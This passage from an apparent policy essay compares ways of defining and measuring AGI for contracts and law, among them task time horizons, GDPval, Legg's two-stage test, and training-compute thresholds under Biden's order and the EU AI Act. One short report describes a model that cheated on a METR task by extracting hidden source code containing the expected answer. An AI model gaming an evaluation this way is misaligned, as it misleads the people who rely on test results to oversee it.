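where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* shows how steeply success falls with length. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours and a *β* of 0.6, both chosen for illustration. At 80 percent reliability its horizon is about 4 hours, and at 99 percent it is a little over a minute, although nobody should trust a fitted curve that far from its data. "A week of work" and "a minute of work" can describe the same model, and an employer would probably care about the higher reliability.

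*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. No model met the standard on work that calls for judgment and has no answer to check.

The measure is also becoming less reliable. The newest models failed few of the tasks in METR's January 2026 set, and in June the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In one task, that model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

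Time horizons look useful for one part of Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, the ability to operate effectively alone for long periods. But they measure how long a task takes a human, and a model may finish a week-long task in a few hours. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a screen than for software tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making real coffee was about two minutes. Hours also can't simply be converted into money for the charter's purposes. On one set of freelance software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it.

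### Tests on paid work

GDPval, a test that OpenAI researchers published in September 2025, comes closest to the charter's wording. It covers 44 occupations that people do mainly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time equaled or beat the human in nearly half the comparisons.

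A month later, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. It consists of whole freelance projects, such as building a game or drawing up plans for a house, and graders judge whether a client would accept the result. The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects.

Two studies measured economically valuable work in the same season, and GDPval's figure was almost twenty times the other's. GDPval's tasks came with a clear brief, while the other study used longer, messier projects. GDPval's standard was also easier to meet, because beating one person's document in a comparison is easier than satisfying a paying client. OpenAI could have cited GDPval to argue that AGI was near, and Microsoft could have cited the other study to argue that it was remote.

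Those scores are now a year old. The testing company Artificial Analysis still runs a version of GDPval, and GPT-5.5 led it in April 2026 with a rating of 1785 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But an AI judge produces the ratings by comparing models with each other, so they can't show whether any model outperforms people.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models more directly, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research group's work is hardly typical of the economy, but together with METR's result on judgment, this finding is evidence against the suggestion by OpenAI's president that Astra could qualify as AGI, at least under the charter's definition.

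Burnell and colleagues see tests like GDPval as a complement to their own. Results on separate faculties can help explain why a system fails, while tests on real work better predict economic effects. A court applying the charter's wording would mostly need tests on real work.

### What "most economically valuable work" leaves out

To apply the charter's phrase, a judge or panel would need a list of jobs, a weight for each job, a human to compare the system with, and a pass mark. The charter supplies a rough pass mark, "most", and nothing else. The earlier example of the clerks and engineers changed only the weights. Here is an invented economy of 100 workers in which all four can change:

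| Job | Workers | Share of wages | Tasks at which the system beats a typical worker | Tasks at which it beats a top-tenth worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 15 | 10% | 95% | 80% |
| Software | 10 | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Law | 5 | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Nursing | 30 | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Building | 40 | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Multiplying each job's result by its weight and adding up gives these totals:

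| Jobs on the list | Weight | Compared with | Work at which the system outperforms people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Wages | A top-tenth worker | 30% |
| All five | Workers | A typical worker | 45% |
| All five | Wages | A typical worker | 52% |
| Desk jobs only | Wages | A top-tenth worker | 60% |
| Desk jobs only | Wages | A typical worker | 89% |
| Desk jobs only | Workers | A typical worker | 91% |

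The system is the same in every row. If "most" means more than half, it counts as AGI in four of the six rows. If the parties had set the threshold at 90 percent, it would qualify only in the last row, and only because bookkeepers outnumber programmers.

GDPval leaves out construction work, which moves the result toward the bottom of the table. Official statistics could supply the number of workers and the wages for each job, but someone would have to decide how to divide a nurse's pay between taking blood pressure and calming a frightened patient.

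### Shane Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularize the term AGI, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental things people can typically do, according to StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, which covers an interview with him. "Full AGI" would also be capable of the rarest human achievements, such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. In the interview, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

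He proposes a test in two stages. A system first has to pass tests of all the usual mental tasks. Teams of people with full access to it then look for anything ordinary people can do that it can't. If they find nothing after months of trying, he would consider it AGI, according to The Decoder. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he allowed that the teams might miss a gap but thought it wouldn't matter for practical purposes.

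A time-limited search for a typical task that the system fails would have given the Microsoft–OpenAI panel a defined procedure and a deadline. The tasks would not need to be weighted, since one failure is enough to refute the claim that AGI has been reached. However, this test would be far too strict for definitions that require a system to perform only "most" tasks, and a prosecutor under the Ban Act could hardly be expected to prove that nobody can find a gap. The parties would also have to agree on which tasks are typical, or they would end up disputing whether a failure to judge musical pitch counts.

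Other forecasters use a stricter definition and expect AGI later. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can judge whether the prediction was right. The panel's definition is close to something a contract could use because it includes a pass mark, a comparison group and a cost limit, but it doesn't list the types of work or their weights.

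### Whether one number can settle the question

The case for a composite score is strongest when people have to make a decision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares ways of defining AGI by how well they could resolve a disputed claim. Hendrycks and colleagues' approach does well by that standard because it draws on a century of test construction and specifies the person to whom a system is compared. It also gave a clear answer for the systems they tested in 2025, which did not qualify. However, the definition doesn't settle whether a system must act on its own or whether performing when prompted is enough.

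The opposing view is that general ability has no agreed unit, so any total score is partly an opinion about which abilities matter. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt AGI is a coherent concept at all. Even rankings of AI models change with the subject tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's combined index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software.

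The doubters are right that these scores aren't scientific measurements, but a contract can still use them. Two companies can agree on what to test, how to weight the results and what total counts as AGI, just as buyers and sellers of catastrophe bonds agree on the wind speed that triggers a payout. Who pays then depends on the total, even if nobody believes it measures intelligence. A score has much less authority over people who never agreed to it. A court trying a developer under the Ban Act would have no reason to prefer Hendrycks's equal weights to anyone else's unless Congress had written them into the law.

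A drafter who wants a numerical test could avoid the worst of the weighting problem by setting a minimum score for every domain. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) similarly requires a system's worst result in every family of tests to clear a threshold. GPT-5 would have failed such a rule on long-term memory, whatever the weights. The drawback is that one odd weakness can delay a finding that AGI has been reached, and a company that stood to lose from that finding would have a reason not to fix the weakness.

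## Training compute as a trigger

A law that relies on test results can apply to a model only after training, when the developer may already be using it internally and thieves may already have copied it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this untenable for systems that could do serious harm. Governments have instead attached duties to training compute.

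### Why lawmakers chose compute

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the bill with the $100 million cost threshold, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should regulate the strongest models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared four kinds of trigger by asking when someone can first measure each one and whether outsiders can check it:

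| Possible trigger | Example | When someone can measure it | Who outside the company could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Number of employees | At any time | Officials with payroll records |
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | Roughly, before training starts | Whoever runs or monitors the data center |
| Test results | Skill at finding software flaws | After training | Testers with access to the model |
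| Reach | Number of commercial users | After release | Often nobody, if anyone can download the model |

Developers already estimate training compute in advance because they have to budget for it. A company can therefore know months ahead that a law will apply and prepare for it, and a regulator can ask for precautions during training. Company size is also easy to know early, but a threshold based on headcount could miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which have fairly few employees, and would cover a huge retailer that was only trying out AI.

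A compute threshold also spares small firms. Belfield expected that it would affect only five to ten of the biggest companies, that each would do a leading training run once or twice a year, and that complying would cost little compared with the run. This assumed that progress would keep depending on ever larger runs. Belfield conceded that the case for a compute threshold would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for such large runs.

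The last reason is that ability rises with compute on average. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, two generations earlier. To test how closely the two are linked, Epoch AI used benchmark scores alone to estimate the training compute of models for which the true figure was known. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate was 1.5×10^25, above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Compute predicts ability, but too loosely to separate models near a threshold. Epoch AI also compared only models with similarly efficient training methods, so the link is even looser between models from different years.

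### Counting from the model

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to correct every parameter after the prediction takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes two operations plus four, and gives the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*:

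*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

If the developer runs the model through the same text twice, the tokens count twice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP*

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of the 10^26 that US drafters have preferred.

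The formula should count only the active parameters in "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because the inactive ones do no arithmetic. DeepSeek's V3, the cheap Chinese model that exposed a weakness in California's cost threshold, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give about 6×10^25, six times the threshold. A statute triggered by parameter count would treat V3 as larger than Llama 3.1 405B, though V3 took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

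### Counting from the hardware

The second method starts from the machines:

*training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization*

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. At peak speed they would do about 2.6×10^25 operations. At 30 percent utilization the total is 7.8×10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and at 50 percent it is 1.3×10^25, which is above it. The company can measure its own utilization, but an outsider has to estimate it.

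A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. It works faster on short, less precise numbers than on long ones, so an outsider who doesn't know which format the developer used can pick the wrong speed. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model on a single chip for a week but did not report the number format, which leaves the operation count uncertain by a factor of four. Neither method gives less weight to a low-precision operation, although it does less.

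Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from the model's details when it has them, because this avoids guessing the chips' utilization. A regulator would want to check that figure against an estimate from the hardware. The developer can report parameters and tokens, and the cloud company's records can show how many chips ran and for how long. If the chips could have done ten times the reported arithmetic, an inspector would have good reason to ask what else they were used for.

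So far this cross-check is only a possibility. The EU's rules and the 2023 US order both relied on companies to report their own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical way to verify them. Self-reporting can fail badly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, and hardly any complied.

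### What belongs in the total

Both formulas are simple once everyone agrees on which work to count. Suppose a hypothetical developer is subject to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training comes later and teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
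| Post-training | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic training text with another model | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| An earlier run that failed | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The developer is below the threshold if the law counts only the first two rows, and above it if the law also counts synthetic text.

The case for counting post-training compute is the strongest, because post-training changes the parameters of the model the law covers. Researchers often leave it out for convenience. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from training compute, and a copy of its dataset on DataHub has further columns for post-training and synthetic data compute. Separate figures are sensible in a database, where readers can add them up, but a court has to decide which ones count under the statute.

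Compute used for synthetic data is harder to count. Generating a token takes only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If a model of the same size generated all the training text and the developer kept all of it, generation would add a third to the training compute. But developers often discard most of what a model generates. If this developer kept one draft in ten, generation would take more than three times as much compute as training. A developer that bought the text from another company might not know how much compute was used to generate it.

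A failed run contributes nothing directly to the finished model, and counting it could put one of two identical models above the threshold only because more of its developer's runs failed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines the usual measure as the compute required to train the final version, which leaves out failed runs. But the developer decides which runs to call failed. If engineers stop a run, fix a fault and resume from a saved copy, the work up to that copy is part of the final model. A law that excludes failed runs has to state that this work counts, or a company could label most of its training an abandoned experiment.

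### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It was the first US federal measure to use a compute threshold for AI models. Under its text in the Federal Register (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

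A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. In notes on the order published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The phrase about easy modification remained in use after the order ended. The drafters of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the Ban Act probably took their versions of it, directly or indirectly, from Biden's text.

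Companies could not tell from this wording whether a planned model would qualify. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and it set interim thresholds. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. They also had to report any data center cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

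The compute thresholds determined who had to report, but they did not match the definition. A model trained only on protein sequences hardly counts as trained on "broad data" or applicable across a wide range of contexts, yet the lower threshold covered "any model" of that kind. GPT-4, trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP, fell well below the higher threshold, even though it was general and, with its safeguards removed, might have met much of the definition.

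The order only required covered companies to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information from industry for national defense. In January 2024 the department surveyed companies it thought were covered. Its September notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposed quarterly reports that would also describe plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly notices of no change. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 for models and 10^20 for clusters, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

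President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, came out the next month. So no publicly known model above the general threshold was released while the order was in force, though companies had to report such training when they planned it.

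The 10^26 threshold remains in state laws and in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but federal policy has moved away from it. Trump's June 2026 order, EO 14409, instead uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### How many models pass the thresholds

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. None of the nine was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because these companies publish too little for outsiders to calculate training compute directly. For some of their models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. It included OpenAI's o3 because the company had probably built it on a model at least as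 capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips to train at that scale.

Any figure for the end of 2026 is therefore an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, companies announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. If that pace had continued, the total would now be near 70. Epoch AI's published estimates above 10^26 include Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26, Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26. The true number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly higher, because the leading companies have since released several generations of models without publishing their compute.

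Forecasters expected rapid growth. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They projected the world's total AI compute, growing about fourfold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method:

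| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario of slow investment to one of fast investment.

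The extrapolated 70 models above 10^25 would put the total on course for the low end of Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 models above 10^26 is for a date only a few weeks away. It may be too high, and outsiders have no good way to check it. As of summer 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, although the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. Secrecy explains part of that. Companies may also have shifted money from giant runs to experiments with better training methods, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals like GPT-5.

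These are also counts of models, not of legal duties. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules do not reach a model sold only in China, so the counts are too high for the EU. The counts also leave out duties that a company may take on by substantially modifying someone else's model.

### What a fixed number covers as methods improve

A compute threshold that once covered a few models gradually covers many. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. The same is happening at higher thresholds because chips are plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A million H100s at 40 percent utilization would perform 10^26 operations in about three days if one training run could use them all.

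Meanwhile, models below the threshold become more capable as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If the central estimate has held since Biden signed his order in October 2023, slightly more than three years ago, a developer today could match what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved then with about 4×10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The figure would be about 1.6×10^25 at the slowest rate in the range and 6×10^23 at the fastest. Some researchers therefore speak of "effective compute", the raw count adjusted for better methods.

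A fixed compute threshold eventually covers too many developers and misses some dangerous models, and how to adjust it depends on the drafter's goal. The threshold has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, but rise as chips get cheaper if it is meant to cover only a handful of leading companies. Belfield took the second view and expected the 10^26 threshold to go up over time. But a model that can help someone make a nerve agent remains just as dangerous when a competitor trains a larger one, so raising the threshold could exempt dangerous models.

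Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In their central forecasts, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may be keeping secret. A company could also start training above the threshold and finish below it because a rival had announced a larger run in the meantime.

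### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues list further problems with training compute as a measure. Different types of model, such as those for text and images, use very different amounts. The measure does not reflect how widely people use a model, which affects how much harm it can do. It also leaves out abilities that companies add at inference, and distillation makes compute harder to count. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that risk does not rise steadily with compute.

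Few defenders of compute thresholds dispute most of this. They reply that the thresholds should only be used to choose which developers to examine. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as a cheap first screen for developers who may need closer scrutiny. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends compute as an initial metric, and Ansari, who wants rules for inference, would still keep it as a pre-screen.

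This reply is convincing for models that the threshold covers unnecessarily. The developer of a harmless model above 10^26 has to do some paperwork and perhaps a round of testing, and then the regulator can leave the model alone. The reply is much weaker for dangerous models that the threshold misses, because nobody examines a model that the first screen didn't flag. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that thresholds work only if models below them are not dangerous and if training an advanced model still takes large clusters that someone is watching. If models below the threshold are dangerous, the law needs another way to cover them, such as letting a regulator designate a model based on its test results. Bommasani and colleagues cite the EU's rules as an example, because an expert panel can alert officials to models below the threshold.

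The reply also depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. Biden's order required a report, so compute did work as a filter. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would add a second stage, mandatory testing. But during the Ban Act's pause on systems at 10^25 or above, nobody would test whether a particular system was dangerous. Compute alone would determine which systems were paused, although most defenders of compute thresholds want them only as a first screen.

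## The EU's general-purpose AI model

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with a procedure for dealing with dangerous models below it. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose AI has applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. The duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce documentation, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them and control their risks.

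### From "significant generality" to a number

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

Unlike definitions of AGI, the EU's definition doesn't compare the model with people. A model could translate, summarize and write poems worse than a bright schoolchild and still qualify if a court thought the results competent. "Significant", "competently" and "wide" are matters of degree, like "most" in OpenAI's charter, and the drafters had no settled usage to rely on. Schwab and colleagues report that the think tank The Future Society compared 28 academic and policy definitions in 2023 and found that they did not converge.

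The European Commission decided that it could not list the abilities a model must have, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute and type of output as a proxy. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The Commission included text and speech because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included image and video generators because they are flexible too, though their range is usually narrower.

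The threshold comes from a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission looked at eight unnamed models of roughly that size and found that training them took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The threshold matches the recital only loosely. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while the smallest, with 600 million, is above it because its developer used 36 trillion.

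The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 because some of the models behind the draft figure came from universities and nonprofits that had trained them only for research. A thousand H100 chips at 40 percent utilization would still reach the higher threshold in only about three days.

A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition, and one below it can fall inside, though the Commission expects both to be exceptional. Its examples include these:

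| Model | Training FLOP | Meets the numerical and output test? | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of web text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | Not general-purpose |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only this |
| Generator of songs from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only this |
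| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No | Not general-purpose |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No | Not general-purpose |

The Commission gives nine examples of models outside the definition, six of which pass the numerical test but are too narrow. Passing that test is therefore not enough, and the main test is still generality. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that "generality" remains undefined.

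None of the nine examples is hard to classify. A model that writes only computer code would be harder, because the Commission counts code as text and a program can do almost anything, but writing programs is arguably a single task. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the guidelines, was therefore too generous in saying they provide "legal certainty", as quoted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. But companies can learn from them how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

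### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Act calls for measuring them with suitable tools, including benchmarks, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

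The Commission expects the bar for "high-impact" capabilities to rise as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. GPT-4, at about 2×10^25, was among the most advanced models in 2023. A new model with the same compute and ability would be far behind the best models today, yet the Act would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have to show otherwise.

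Lawyers also disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the Act's upper tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Under the Commission's reading, a model enters the tier as soon as it has the capabilities, though its provider can then argue that it poses no such risk. The two readings differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof.

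A company that decides on March 1 to train a model with 2.3×10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and by March 15 at the latest, because it already knows that the model will pass the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a company that honestly reported 9×10^24 could have used nearly 1.2×10^25.

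If the company had expected to stay below the threshold, it would have to keep counting training compute after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run starts as work on the same model, so later training adds to the total. A model could therefore enter the upper tier a year after customers began using it. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating training text that isn't public, even text the company discarded. It excludes compute used for evaluations and for failed experiments that only gave the engineers information.

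### Arguing against the presumption

When the company notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model should not be in the upper tier. It might use test results, or forecasts of them before training ends, to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The burden of proof is on the company, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25, so an argument that might work at 1.1×10^25 would be much harder to make at 10^26.

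Alternatively, the company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, training it to refuse such requests reduces a risk that the company has to manage anyway. That seems right, since people can often remove refusals easily, but it leaves the company few grounds for this argument.

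The company must comply with the upper-tier duties while it waits for an answer. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the company see the file and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, but it must notify again if the facts change substantially. Few companies will want to tell a regulator, even in confidence, that their newest model will be mediocre. The option is most useful to a developer that used a lot of compute and got a poor result, or that trains large models well behind the leaders.

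### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also decide to put a model in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The criteria cover the model's size, training data and compute, its performance on benchmarks, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as biological sequences.

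Annex XIII also includes a model's reach among its criteria, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The EU has around 30 million businesses, so a cheap model that many shops use to answer email could pass this threshold without being able to do anything dangerous. The Commission would still have to designate the model to place it in the upper tier.

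*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use this power to designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It argues that ESM3 is among the best models of its kind and could help with some of the steps toward a biological weapon. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences supports the argument, but the Commission can only designate a general-purpose model. ESM3 designs proteins instead of writing language, and the Commission considers a weather model trained with the same amount of compute too narrow to count, so the proposal would probably fail however dangerous ESM3 is. Biden's 2023 order avoided this problem with a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and the Act has no equivalent.

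Six months after a model is designated, its provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it gives new and detailed reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission as required. In that case the duties apply from the date the model met the test, and the provider may face a fine.

### Who becomes a provider

A company can become a provider without selling anything. The Commission counts a free download, access through an API or a chatbot on a website as putting a model on the market. It also counts internal use if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's reading is wider than Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of "deploy", which leaves out internal use, but narrower than the Ban Act's, which includes all of it. A foreign developer can avoid the AI Act by clearly excluding the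 EU from its distribution terms. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU, that company becomes the provider.

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually don't become providers. Under the Commission's test, a company becomes one if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. By the previous section's estimates, that threshold is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than it would take to train a new model in the upper tier, and about 1.1×10^24 for DeepSeek's V3. A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify the Llama model and have no provider duties, while another that used a fifth as much on V3 would have them.

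The Commission defends the relative test on the grounds that training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would affect small and large models unequally. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models.

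The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high bar as a way to let most developers build on existing models without extra duties. But some of the most dangerous modifications, such as removing a model's refusals, take far too little compute to come near the one-third threshold. The Commission justifies new duties for big modifications on the ground that the original provider could not have foreseen their effects, which implies that the provider should foresee smaller changes like these in its own risk assessment. That works when the provider controls access to the model, but less well once anyone can download the weights, because the provider can foresee the tampering but can't stop it.

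Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, have instead proposed judging a modified model by how much its behavior differs from the original's. This would work better for dangerous changes that take little compute. But small firms would have to run tests instead of dividing one number by another, and the Commission wanted a criterion they could check easily.

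### Duties, open models and fines

| Duty | General-purpose | General-purpose, open-source | With systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
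| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission about the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
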